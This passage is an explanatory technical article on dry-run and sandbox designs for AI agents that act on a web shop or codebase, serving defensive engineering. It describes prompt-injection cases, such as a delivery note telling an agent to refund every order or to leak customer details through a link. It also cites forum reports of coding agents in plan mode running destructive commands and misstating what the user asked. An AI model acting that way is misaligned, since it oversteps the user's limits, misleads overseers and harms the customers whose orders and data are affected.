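# Dry-run modes for AI agents that act on real software

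## How an agent acts on software, and what a dry run withholds

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It observes a software system, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. An agent with access to a shop's admin page or a command line can change records, move money and send messages, and some of these actions are hard to undo. In a dry run, the agent works towards its task while the software around it withholds some or all of the real effects of its actions. That software can let the agent look at the screen but refuse everything else, record each action the agent requests without carrying it out, or give the agent a separate copy of the system to act on.

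### The agent loop

A language model cannot press a button or run a command. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model said to be "using a tool" only proposes a call to that tool, and that another program has to run the call and return the output. This program, the executor, carries out the model's chosen action, changes it or refuses it. Developers also call it the harness, the orchestrator or "your application".

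For an agent that works through the screen, OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a five-step loop. The developer's program sends the model a task. The model returns one or more actions, and the program reads them, runs them in order, captures the updated screen and sends the image back. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. The nine kinds of action include clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and taking a screenshot, and the first turn often contains only a screenshot request. Google describes the same loop for its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* differs in requiring an image back only for a screenshot or a zoomed view. After a click, the program may reply with just the text "OK", which becomes important once the program starts withholding actions.

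The model can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Anthropic warns that such a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn, so it advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action. An executor that withholds effects also has to handle each action individually.

Other agents call tools or run shell commands and never look at a screen. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, which Codex runs before appending the output to the prompt and querying the model again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so each choice is based on the full history until the prompt grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Some agents use both the screen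 and shell commands. In *HybridCUA* (2026), the agent receives the current screenshot and the output of the last shell command at each step.

### The duplicate orders

For example, suppose two customers of a web shop have each pressed the order button twice, and the owner asks an agent to cancel the duplicate orders. The agent takes a screenshot of the admin page, which shows that orders 1041 and 1042 have the same customer and items, as do 1057 and 1058. It opens order 1042 and clicks Cancel. A dialog appears with a box, already ticked, labelled "refund and notify the customer". The owner never mentioned emailing customers, but the agent leaves the box ticked and clicks Confirm. It then goes back to the list and opens 1058.

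The shop is invented but the dialog is realistic. On the e-commerce platform Shopify, cancelling an order includes choices about refunding the customer, restocking the items and notifying the customer, according to Shopify's *Canceling orders*. On the separate refund screen, the notification box is ticked by default, according to Shopify's *Refunding orders*. An agent that calls tools would do the whole job in one call per order. Shopify's *Cancel an order* describes a call that refunds the customer, sends a notification, restocks the inventory and records a reason. In the 2025-04 version of that call, the notification setting defaults to false, according to Shopify (2025), so an agent that overlooks the setting sends an email when it uses the refund screen but not when it uses the call. The same version of the call also voids authorised payments even when the caller has set the refund option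 to false.

The two kinds of agent also give the executor very different information. A tool call names the operation it performs. The clicks on Cancel and Confirm each arrive as a click at a pair of pixel coordinates, just like the harmless click that opened the order. Google's Gemini 3 models attach a short statement of intent to each action. In Google's example, the intent is to click a search box and type a destination. The statement helps a person who reads the record afterwards, but it isn't independent evidence of what the click would do, because the model wrote it.

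### State, side effects and notation

The state is everything in the system that an action could change, whether or not it is visible on screen. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists application memory, hidden parts of the page, network state, files and databases as parts of the state. In the shop, the state includes the status of order 1042, the stock count, the payment record, the queue of outgoing mail and whether the dialog is open.

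Researchers usually model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for an agent that acts on a system it can only partly see. A simplified version is enough for dry runs. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$. The agent does not receive $s_t$ itself. It receives an observation

$$o_t = O(s_t),$$

which for a screen agent is the screenshot. It then chooses an action from the history of observations and actions so far,

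$$a_t = \pi(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model together with its instructions. Once the executor carries the action out, the system moves to its next state,

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) likewise treats the observation as a function of the state, and *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) writes $T$ as a map from a state and an action to a state. For an agent that runs shell commands, $o_t$ must also include the last command's output, which can be done by treating the terminal's contents as part of the state.

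Real systems are less predictable than the formulas suggest. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) calls the computing environment only "mostly-deterministic", and *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* lists network latency and delayed page updates among the reasons why the same action can lead to different results. In a live shop, customers and staff also keep changing $s$ while the agent is thinking. The model usually picks its output with some randomness, so $\pi$ may give a different action for the same history.

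Since $O$ discards most of the state, two different states can look identical. For example, the order page may show "Cancelled" for order 1042 whether or not the customer has received an email. An agent may also receive a response before the cancellation is complete, because Shopify's cancellation call returns a background job with a field for whether the job is done.

A side effect is any change that an action causes to the state or to the world outside the system. Even opening the dialog is a side effect, though closing it undoes the change. Clicking Confirm is the commit, when prepared changes become lasting in the real system. The refund goes through, the stock count rises and the shop emails the customer. No later action inside the shop can recall that email. An action can also cause harm before the commit. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a web form as transmitting it, even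 before the form is submitted.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets providers label a tool's side effects in four ways: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether it reaches external parties. A tool with no labels is treated as the worst case on all four. A tool that cancels, refunds and emails would presumably count as destructive and as reaching external parties. But Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that the labels are hints and enforce nothing, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. An executor that uses these labels to decide what to withhold is therefore only as reliable as whoever wrote them.

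### What a dry run withholds

In the notation above, a dry run intervenes between $a_t$ and $T$. The agent still chooses actions, but some or all of their real side effects do not happen. The Wordorigins entry *dry run* (2023) and World Wide Words' *Dry run* trace the term to American firefighting contests of the 1880s, in which hose companies raced to a hydrant and coupled up their hoses without using any water.

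A familiar example in computing is the file-copying program rsync, whose dry-run option compares the source with the destination and prints what rsync would copy or delete, but changes nothing. The manual recommends a dry run before using the option that deletes files at the destination. According to the manual, the itemised list of changes should be exactly the same in the dry run and the real run that follows, barring deliberate trickery and failed system calls, and any other difference is a bug. Some statistics, such as the number of bytes sent, do differ because the dry run sends no file data.

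rsync can meet that standard because it is a fixed procedure, and its list of changes follows almost entirely from the files as they stand before the run. An agent's list of actions does not. Each $a_t$ depends on the observations before it, and once the executor has withheld an action, the next observation may not be the one that the real run would have produced. So a dry run of an agent needs a second design decision that rsync never faced, namely what to give the agent in place of the real result.

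A dry run that closely resembles a real run can also be mistaken for one. raf (2020), in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync*, quotes a user who kept wondering why his files had not moved, until he remembered that he had left the dry-run option on. Agents make this mistake easier. A Codex run ends with a message to the user, and in Bolin's example the message is that the agent has added a file. An agent that mistook a dry run for a real one could report that it has cancelled the duplicates when both orders are still open. The owner needs the executor's record of what happened, because the agent's summary may be honestly mistaken.

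### Three designs

In a screenshot-only dry run, the executor carries out screen captures and refuses every other action. The agent can still request clicks, but at the execution step of the loop the executor returns a refusal instead of applying $T$ and returning a result. In the shop, the agent can read the list and name 1042 and 1058 as the orders it would cancel, but it never reaches the dialog. Anthropic's toolset suits this design because a developer can switch off each of its 17 tools individually and leave the screenshot on.

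Recording goes one step further into the loop, changing both the execution step and the observation that follows it. The executor enters each withheld action in an action log and gives the agent a stand-in result, which is whatever it tells the agent in place of the real result. For a click, the stand-in can be the plain "OK" that an ordinary executor might have sent anyway. But if the executor withheld the click on Cancel, an accurate screenshot taken next shows no dialog, and the agent has to make sense of a click that apparently succeeded and did nothing.

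With a sandboxed copy, the agent runs the same loop on a separate instance of the system, whose starting state $s'_0$ resembles the real $s_0$ as closely as possible. Actions execute in the copy, so $s'_{t+1} = T'(s'_t, a_t)$, and the agent observes $O(s'_t)$. The agent can open the dialog, tick the box, and click Confirm, which cancels order 1042 in the copy. $T'$ may differ from $T$, for instance when a test version of the payment service approves every refund. The copy's actions are meant to stay isolated from the original system, but that isolation can fail. If the copy still holds the password of the shop's live mail server, the customer gets a real email about an order that was cancelled only in the copy.

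OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tell developers to run screen agents in a sandbox, such as an isolated browser, container or virtual machine. This protects the computer the agent runs on, but the word "sandbox" causes some confusion because an agent logged in to the real shop from inside one still cancels real orders. A dry run of the duplicate-order task therefore needs a copy of the shop.

### Two questions for a dry run

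People often don't separate the question of whether a dry run can itself do harm from the question of whether the real run would go well.

Whether the dry run can do harm depends on what the executor lets through. To assess this, a developer should examine the executor's code, the account's permissions and the network connections, and consider every action the agent might request, including unexpected ones. A single run without incident is weak evidence because it tries only a few of the possible actions. Gaps are easy to miss. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Testing the shell therefore doesn't show whether those other tools are safe.

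Whether the real run would go well depends mainly on the model and what it will see. The agent has to cancel 1042 and keep 1041, notice the ticked box, and ask the owner about the emails instead of just clicking Confirm. A dry run helps predict whether it would do these things only to the extent that what the agent sees in the dry run resembles what it would see in the real one.

The two aims conflict. An executor that refused every action, screenshots included, would be harmless but would reveal almost nothing about the agent. A screenshot-only run shows which orders the agent picks out, but not whether it would untick the box. A sandboxed copy can show both if it has the same dialog, but somebody has to make sure the copy is isolated from real systems. If no customer receives an email during a dry run, the executor may be the only reason, and the agent might still have left the box ticked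 in a real run.

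## Dry runs that permit only screenshots

For a screenshot-only dry run, the executor needs little more than a short list of permitted actions. The agent can take screenshots of the shop as often as the task requires, but it can't click, type, scroll or drag.

### What the executor runs and refuses

Thirteen of the 17 tools in Anthropic's toolset send mouse or keyboard input: five kinds of click, dragging, moving the pointer, pressing the mouse button, releasing it, scrolling, typing, pressing a key and holding one down. The other four take a full screenshot, capture a zoomed view of one region, report the pointer's position and wait for a set time. A screenshot-only executor should also allow the zoom, because a model often receives the full screen at reduced size and may not be able to read an order number on it.

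Listing the actions an executor permits is safer than listing the ones it forbids. Anthropic notes that a later version of the toolset can add tools, and an executor that blocks only forbidden actions would run any new tool missing from its list. The executor also has to check which toolset a request belongs to, since a developer's own tool can share a name with one of Anthropic's.

A developer can either withhold the clicking tools from the model or provide them and return an error whenever the model calls one. Without them, the model will probably describe in words what it would do. If it calls one and gets an error, the developer at least learns where it tried to click.

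Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch of actions at the first failure and to answer each later action with a fixed message saying that the action did not run. An executor that follows this rule and refuses a click will also skip any screenshot later in the batch, so the agent has to request it again on its next turn.

In the duplicate-orders task, the agent finds both pairs in the order list and asks to click order 1042. The executor refuses, so neither the order page nor the dialog that its Cancel button opens appears. The agent finishes by naming orders 1042 and 1058. The owner can check this answer against the list and will notice if the agent has paired the wrong orders or picked the earlier order of a pair.

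But the run can't test how the agent would handle the ticked box in that dialog, and the agent can't see anything that appears only on the order page, such as a customer's note explaining that the second parcel is for a neighbour. The owner can test somewhat more by doing the clicking, opening the dialog and asking the agent what it would do next.

### ComputerUse's dry-run flag

Glama's *ComputerUse* describes a desktop agent for Windows that captures the screen, requests exactly one action from a vision model, carries it out and captures the screen again. With the dry-run flag, the program validates each action but does not move the mouse or type. The instructions advise starting with dry runs.

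Validation checks that the model's reply is a single, properly formed action from a list of 18, so a properly formed click on the wrong order would presumably pass. The instructions don't specify what the model receives after the program withholds a click. The app displays each validated action on a timeline, so the flag also gives the user some of what a recording dry run provides.

### Claude's view-only level

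Claude has a view-only level that looks similar but serves a different purpose. When Claude works on a person's own desktop, it asks for permission to use each application, and the type of application determines how much control the permission gives. In September 2026, Anthropic listed three fixed levels:

| Level | What Claude can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the application through screen captures | Web browsers and trading platforms |
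| Click only | Use the mouse for clicks and scrolling, with no keyboard input | Terminals and code editors |
| Full control | Use both mouse and keyboard, including dragging and shortcuts | All other applications |

View-only screen control of browsers is a standing permission, not a dry run, because Claude may still complete the task by other means. Anthropic explains that the limit steers Claude towards more precise tools, such as a direct connection to the service or Claude in Chrome, its browser tool. If the shop owner had set up Claude in Chrome, Claude could still use it to cancel order 1042.

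Actions in one application can also affect another. When Claude clicks a link in an email app, the page may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. In *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic acknowledges that it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

Anthropic's pages give different access levels for trading platforms. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* listed them as view-only in June 2026 and still did in late October. As of November 2026, the Cowork page lists trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default. The policy may not have changed in November, because the Ars Technica article *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026) had already described such apps as off limits by default in March. Perhaps Anthropic blocks them at first and grants only view access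 to a user who lifts the block, but neither page explains the difference. Anyone who relies on one of these levels would do well to test it in their installed version.

### The safety argument

The argument that a screenshot-only dry run is harmless has two premises. Let $C$ be the set of capture actions. The executor applies $T$ only when $a_t$ belongs to $C$, and a capture leaves the state as it was:

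$$T(s, c) = s \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } c \in C.$$

A refused action never reaches the system, so, like a screenshot, it changes nothing. Therefore $s_{t+1} = s_t$ at every step, and the state remains $s_0$. In a live shop, other people also change the state, but none of the changes come from the agent.

This argument does not depend on the model, $\pi$, so the conclusion is the same whether the model is competent, confused, or following malicious text on the page. The main attraction of the design is that a developer can check its safety without predicting how the model will behave. However, each premise of the argument has exceptions.

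### Where the software enforces the block

A developer can write the screenshot-only restriction into the model's instructions, build it into the executor, or have the operating system enforce it. Whether other actions can still reach the system depends on which method the developer uses.

An instruction such as "only take screenshots" restricts $\pi$ but does not change $T$. The model will usually comply, but if it requests a click anyway, the click happens. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in a web page or an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. A restriction in the prompt can therefore fail when the agent encounters such commands, which is when the owner most needs it.

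Users of coding agents have complained about modes that sounded as if they would block changes but didn't. In *Planning-Mode outbreak*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reports that even with planning mode on, the agent twice started implementing a plan while the user was still refining it. According to a reply, the mode makes the agent think harder but does not stop it from acting. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* supports that reading, since it describes a mode in which the agent "can plan before executing tasks". The reply suggests telling the agent to make no changes, but that is only an instruction in the prompt. A user in *How to stop Gemini 3 Pro from aggressively rewriting code without permission?* wanted something firmer, like the switch between planning and building in OpenCode, another coding agent.

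Plan Mode in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is meant to hold the agent back until the user approves the plan. Yet in *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, Cursor confirmed a bug that made the agent go straight to implementation. The agent had also attributed to the user a request to implement the plan that the user never wrote. In *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, a user reported that the agent ran destructive commands despite the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and Cursor asked for evidence to investigate. Forum reports like these can't establish how often such failures occur, but they show that a developer can't infer from a mode's name that it is enforced.

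A block in the executor works whether or not the model follows its instructions, provided the code is correct. macOS can add a second barrier because it has separate permissions for Screen Recording, which lets an agent see the screen, and Accessibility, which lets it click and type. OpenAI and Anthropic ask users to grant both. But according to syedazharmbnr1's *Computer Use MCP Server*, that program can take screenshots without Accessibility permission, while its mouse and keyboard tools return errors. Withholding Accessibility therefore limits the agent to screenshots even if the executor's list has a bug.

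The same instructions tell users to grant the macOS permission to the terminal application that starts the program. If the owner already gave that terminal Accessibility permission for another purpose, the agent's program presumably has it as well.

These blocks on clicking and typing don't help if the agent can act another way. syedazharmbnr1's program also includes a tool that runs shell commands. If the computer holds a key to the shop's programming interface, one command could cancel order 1042 and refund the customer without a click. It is common to give an agent both screen tools and a shell. In its introductory example, Anthropic gives Claude a shell and a file editor alongside the screen tools, and notes that Claude typically uses them together.

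Some products deal with these other routes separately. OpenAI applies sandbox and approval settings to Codex's shell commands, and it bars Codex from operating terminal apps through the screen because that could bypass those settings. Osaurus's *Computer Use* describes a Mac agent that can write and run scripts in AppleScript, Apple's automation language, under a third macOS permission. ComputerUse avoids the problem by giving its model no way to run shell commands.

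The shop owner can also give the agent an account that can view orders but not change them. The shop's server then rejects the cancellation, whether the request comes from a click, a script or a shell command. This works even if nobody has anticipated every way the agent could send the request from its computer, but the shop has to offer such an account.

### Side effects of reading

A screenshot copies what is already on the display. If the owner has already opened the order list, capturing it is very unlikely to change anything in the shop. But an agent with its own browser may start from a blank window, and then something has to load the page before the agent can capture it.

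A browser normally loads a page by sending a GET request, which HTTP, the web's basic protocol, uses for retrieving things. The HTTP specification classes GET as a "safe" method. It describes safe methods as "essentially read-only", in a passage quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, meaning that the browser does not ask for any change. The same passage says that the server may still cause side effects. Some are trivial, such as the logs and statistics that MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* mentions, but others can cost money. W3C's *Safe interactions*, a slide from 2004, warned against publishing links that charge a credit card when followed, since search engines may follow them too.

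A year later, in May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which did much the same thing from inside people's browsers. It fetched the pages behind links in advance so that they would load faster. Soon afterwards, pages started disappearing from Backpack, a new web application by 37signals. According to Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), the program was fetching the addresses behind links such as "delete this". It also bypassed the "Are you sure?" dialogs, because they were scripts that ran when a person clicked, and the program retrieved the address without clicking.

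Google had tried to avoid this. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reports that Web Accelerator skipped links containing a question mark because Google assumed that links for functions such as deletion usually have one. Google conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletion should technically use a button instead of a link, but pointed out that many sites depart from the standards. The standard itself allows exceptions, as Willison (2005) observed in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, because its wording is only that GET requests "SHOULD NOT" take actions.

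37signals traced the deletions to Web Accelerator and blocked it, though commenters on its post disagreed about which links the program fetched, and one suspected a caching fault instead. David Heinemeier Hansson argued in a comment that developers had counted on login pages to keep out programs that follow links automatically. Web Accelerator ran in the user's browser, so it was already past the login page, as is an agent that the owner has signed in to the shop.

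One of the users Hicks interviewed kept losing his email session, apparently because Web Accelerator was fetching the sign-out link. Browsers today still do not fetch arbitrary links in advance, and dri.es' *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching* gives the same example to explain why.

If the executor lets the agent open any address, the agent can therefore change something just by looking at a page. For example, if the shop's admin page has an ordinary link that cancels an order, the agent could cancel order 1042 by opening that link. Having the owner open the pages, or having the executor load only addresses that somebody has checked, is safer.

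Read receipts can cause a milder version of the problem. Many messaging programs mark a message as read once it has been open on the screen, and some notify the sender. An agent that can only take screenshots can't open a message, so whoever opens it triggers the receipt. But if the executor opens the inbox for the agent, the dry run may notify a customer that the shop has read their complaint.

### Scrolling, hovering, menus and waiting

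Some actions fall between looking and acting. Osaurus sorts its agent's actions into reading, navigating, editing and consequential actions such as sending or purchasing. It counts waiting as reading, and scrolling and clicking a link as navigating. Its "Read-only" setting still lets the agent navigate, so it is looser than a screenshot-only dry run.

| Action | Usual effect | What else it can do | In a screenshot-only dry run |
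|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | Moves the visible part of the page | Load more records, mark items as seen, change a value in a selected field | Refuse |
| Hovering | Shows a tooltip or highlights a link | Open a menu, make the browser request the linked page | Refuse |
| Opening a menu | Shows more options | Nothing lasting in most programs, but it requires a click or key press | Refuse |
| Waiting | Lets the page finish loading | Give timers and automatic saves time to run | Allow, with a time limit |

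Even hovering, which seems the most harmless of these, can lead to a request that a careful site owner would want to prevent. Google's *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* describes an optional setting for websites that makes Chrome start loading a linked page once the pointer has rested on the link for 200 milliseconds. Google's example configuration excludes links that add items to a shopping cart and links to the administration pages of WordPress, a common website program.

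Opening a menu is usually harmless, but the executor can't easily identify such a click from its coordinates. Osaurus has more information because its agent works mainly from a list of labelled buttons and fields that macOS supplies. Osaurus always treats a button labelled Send, Delete or Purchase as consequential, and its classifier can raise an action's category but never lower it.

Such a system would let the agent open order 1042 and read its details, so the run would be more informative. But the run's safety would then depend on the classifier. A classifier that goes by labels might block a click on the shop's Cancel button, although the click only opens a dialog. A classifier that allows all ordinary links would repeat Web Accelerator's mistake.

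Waiting needs no input, and most of what happens during a wait would have happened without the agent. But Anthropic's wait tool can pause for up to 300 seconds, and an agent that calls it repeatedly could keep the owner's session open for hours, which is a reason to limit the total time.

If the dry run does not allow scrolling and orders 1057 and 1058 are below the visible part of the list, the agent will report one duplicate and miss the other. The owner may then conclude that the agent is bad at the task. To avoid this, the owner can scroll between captures or enlarge the window. A browser executor may be able to capture the whole page at once.

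### What the design protects and what it exposes

If both premises hold, the agent can't alter the shop's data or settings, move money or send messages. This covers mistakes, such as clicking 1041 instead of 1042. It also covers clicks caused by prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a page, file or image as an instruction from its user. For example, a customer could write in a delivery note, visible in the order list, that the assistant should refund every open order. The agent might request all the necessary clicks, but the executor would refuse each one.

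The design does not keep anything on the screen secret, because every screenshot goes to the model. Unless the model runs on the owner's computer, the names and purchases in the order list go to whichever company hosts it. Strictly speaking, this transfer is a side effect that the dry run fails to prevent, because it changes the world outside the shop. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude's computer use with apps that contain other people's personal information, which would rule out most shops' order pages.

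Owners may also misjudge where the screenshots go. ComputerUse is described as a local agent, but the timings in its instructions come from two models with "cloud" in their names, which suggests that the screenshots left the computer in those runs. The program also saves its latest screenshots and a run history to disk, and its instructions tell users to keep those files private.

Injected text can also affect the agent's written answer. Suppose the note on order 1042 claims that support staff have already confirmed 1041 as the duplicate. The agent may repeat this in its report, and an owner who trusts the report could then cancel the wrong order by hand. The executor would have nothing to block, because the agent never asked for a click. An injected instruction could also make the agent put customers' details in the address of a link, so that the owner sends those details to the linked site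 by opening it. Anthropic scans screenshots for likely injections and prompts Claude to check whether an instruction came from the user, but it keeps its other precautions in place and recommends isolating Claude from sensitive data.

Hiding other applications reduces what a screenshot can reveal. When Claude controls the screen from the command line, Anthropic hides every application that the user has not approved. The terminal window stays visible to the user but is left out of the screenshots, which keeps the text of the agent's own session from reaching the model a second time in an image. Hiding the other applications protects the owner's email and bank statements, but not the customers' details, because those are in the window that the agent needs.

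Masking goes further by covering text inside the window. Osaurus sends no screenshots to a cloud model unless the user allows it. Even then, it first processes the image on the user's computer, finding the text and painting over all of it. If that step fails, it doesn't send the screenshot. Users can choose to cover only names, emails, numbers and other details that a detector recognises as sensitive, but Osaurus warns that the detection isn't perfect.

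Either kind of masking hides what the agent needs to find the duplicate orders. If all the text is covered, a screenshot of the order list shows only solid boxes. If only the sensitive text is covered, the items may still be legible but the customers' names are not, so the agent can't tell a duplicate order from two people buying the same lamp. Replacing each name with the same code each time would keep the match visible, provided the software recognised the name wherever it appeared.

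## Recording intended actions without executing them

A screenshot-only dry run shows little of what the agent would do after its first click. A recording dry run shows more because the agent gets real results for its lookups and a stand-in result for each change it requests.

### From request to log entry

Suppose the shop's agent works through tool calls. When it asks for the list of open orders, the executor intercepts the call before it reaches the shop and checks whether it only reads or also writes. Listing orders is a read, so the executor runs the call and returns the real list. The agent then calls the cancellation tool for order 1042. This is a write, so the executor logs the tool's name and arguments without contacting the shop and returns a stand-in result such as "success". The agent makes the same call for order 1058 and finishes. The log now has two entries, and both orders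 are still open.

If $c$ is the classifier that sorts actions into reads and writes, the state develops as

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} T(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } c(a_t) = \text{read} \\ s_t & \text{if } c(a_t) = \text{write.} \end{cases}$$

The agent therefore changes nothing as long as every action passes through the executor and every action that $c$ labels a read leaves the state unchanged. This safety argument has the same form as the one for screenshots, but it depends on every call that the classifier might let through, rather than on a handful of capture actions that a developer could check by hand.

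Some programs avoid having to classify calls by not executing reads either. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes an option that returns a placeholder containing the tool's name and arguments for every call. With this option, the agent would never see the order list and couldn't find the duplicates. The option is more useful for testing rules about which calls to permit, because ai-tool-guard still applies its rules to each call.

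### GitHub's staged mode

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets the owners of a code repository describe a recurring job, such as sorting new bug reports, in ordinary language and have an agent do it on GitHub's automation service. Even in a live run, the agent can't write to GitHub directly. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent reads through a read-only connection and hands its changes to a separate program, which holds them until the agent has exited.

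Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), when an agent requests a new issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or task), the gateway checks that the request has the right fields, appends it to a file and replies "success". After the agent exits, another job, which has the write permission the agent lacks, reads the file. It removes unsafe content, checks the number of requests and their targets against the configured limits, and creates the issue.

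In staged mode, that job writes a preview into the run's summary instead of creating the issue. The agent gets the same reply either way, because even in a live run "success" only confirms that the gateway has recorded the request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* states that the identifier returned with each recorded call acknowledges "recording, not execution success". Unlike most dry runs that record actions, GitHub's doesn't have to invent a result that the live system would have supplied. The disadvantage is that an agent in a live run doesn't find out whether its changes worked, so it can't correct a failed one.

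The preview varies with the type of output. GitHub's *Staged Mode* lists the title, text, labels and assignees for a new issue. For a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the preview has the title, description, branch and diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code). If the agent tries to start another workflow, the preview shows only that workflow's name and inputs, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere to learn what it would do.

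A user can also stage a single type of output, for example by previewing pull requests while the agent posts comments for real. GitHub presents this as a way to pilot one risky type. The live outputs can still do harm, and they can contradict the staged ones. For example, the agent might post a comment announcing a pull request that exists only in the preview. The agent can prevent this by declaring that the comment depends on the pull request, but it isn't required to. If it does, GitHub won't post the comment, because a staged result doesn't count as a success.

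GitHub has no built-in output for cancelling an order in a web shop, so the owner would have to write a custom job for it. Staged mode doesn't automatically block a custom job's actions. GitHub sets an environment variable to "true", and the job's code has to check that variable, skip the real operation and produce a preview. The quick-start example in GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* posts a message to Slack without this check, so anyone who copied it and switched on staged mode would presumably still send the message.

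### Architect

Architect, a command-line coding agent, divides ten tools into two fixed lists, according to its *dry run* page. The five tools that read, list and search files run normally. Architect withholds the other five, which write, edit, patch and delete files and run shell commands. For each withheld call, it stores the tool's name, a short description and the full arguments. The agent receives a result with the status "success" and text that starts with "[DRY-RUN] Would execute". This text shows the agent that it is in a dry run, whereas GitHub's agent gets the ordinary reply.

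The summary that Architect prints at the end is much shorter than the record. It might list an edit as just the editing tool and the path of the file, and it cuts off long commands. A reviewer who reads only the summary may learn that the agent planned to edit the login code but not how, and could miss a harmful part at the end of a long command. In the separate report that Architect can produce, the field for modified files lists the files that the agent planned to modify, so a reader who doesn't know about the dry run would think they had changed.

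Architect withholds every shell command, so it doesn't have to check whether each one is safe. However, the agent also loses harmless commands and can't run the project's tests.

### Errors in sorting reads from writes

Foreguard is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and previews calls that would change something. It checks every word in a tool's name because, in an example from its documentation, a classifier that looked only at the first word would run get_and_delete as a read. It treats a call as a write unless the call is clearly a read. Foreguard also inspects the arguments, since a tool that fetches web pages can send a DELETE request if the agent asks for one. The arguments can make the classification stricter but never more lenient.

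Foreguard's developer tested the name check on 98 tools from ten servers. The tools' developers had labelled 63 of them as reads or writes, and Foreguard's results matched 51 of those labels. The other 12 tools were labelled as reads but treated as writes, so no labelled write was mistaken for a read. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, excludes the 35 unlabelled tools and assumes the labels are correct. The 12 errors would also give the agent stand-in results for harmless lookups, so it would have to plan without the real information.

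An executor that relied only on safety labels would often find none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no safety labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from 195 randomly drawn servers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found a lower share, 26.0%, in a census of 98,291 tools. One publisher supplied a large part of the tools in the census, which may explain some of the difference.

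Tool descriptions may not distinguish reads from writes either. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the 128 functions in a popular test of tool-calling models in *CAREFUL-Bench* and found that none of the descriptions mentioned the function's effects. They ran each function in a simulator and compared the state before and after, which identified 79 reads and 49 writes. This is more reliable than guessing from names, but it requires a simulator or a copy of the system, which a developer who chose recording may not have.

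One of the 49 writes was `cd`, which changes the current folder. It is harmless and alters only hidden state, but if the executor withheld it, the agent's next command would list or read files in the wrong folder. An executor that withholds every write can therefore mislead the agent about what it is reading.

Shell commands are harder to classify because one line can both read and write. The shop's agent might send a line that finds the duplicate orders and passes each one to a cancellation command. The executor can't run the line without cancelling the orders, but if it withholds the line, the agent doesn't get the list of duplicates.

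A list of safe commands can also let through commands that make changes, depending on how much of each command the program compares with the list. The coding tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a default list of read-only commands that run without asking the user, including `cat` and `git branch`. But `cat a > b` overwrites the file b, and `git branch -D` deletes a branch.

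A correctly classified read can also do harm by sending information out. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one "external read", which fetches a web page. The agent can put data in the page's address. If a dry run allowed this as an ordinary read, text injected into a delivery note could make the agent send customers' details to an outside site. The shop's data wouldn't change, and the log of withheld actions wouldn't include the request.

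### Tools outside the dry run

A dry-run mode can withhold only the calls it intercepts, however accurately it classifies them. Reacher gives Claude several tools, including a browser and a tool that runs commands on remote servers over SSH, a standard protocol for remote access. Its dry-run mode intercepts only the SSH command tool, so the browser and the other tools still run for real. If the browser were signed in to the shop, the agent might still be able to cancel order 1042 through the admin page during a dry run. Reacher's documentation states this limitation clearly.

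In dry-run mode, Reacher's SSH tool checks commands against the user's blocklist and permitted folders, then returns those that pass instead of running them. This is stricter than it needs to be, because it also holds back commands that only read information, such as `df -h /`, which reports how full a disk is. An agent investigating a full disk would therefore get no measurements.

Foreguard covers only the tool server that the user places it in front of. If the agent also has a built-in shell, commands sent through it presumably bypass Foreguard. Architect can use tools from remote services, but neither of its two lists includes any, so users should test how the dry run treats them.

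An audit in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) gives an idea of how large both kinds of gap can be. A program searched the source code of 1,000 repositories for destructive tools, and researchers then checked 40 of the repositories by hand and found 319 such tools. The program had missed 131 of them and had found another 134 without flagging them, so it flagged only 54, about one in six. A better classifier would not have helped with the 131 tools that the program never found. An executor sees live calls instead of source code, so its rates would differ.

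GitHub keeps write credentials away from the agent, so if a call bypasses the recording program, GitHub's servers should still reject the change. The shop owner could get the same protection by combining the action log with the view-only account described earlier.

### What a log entry leaves open

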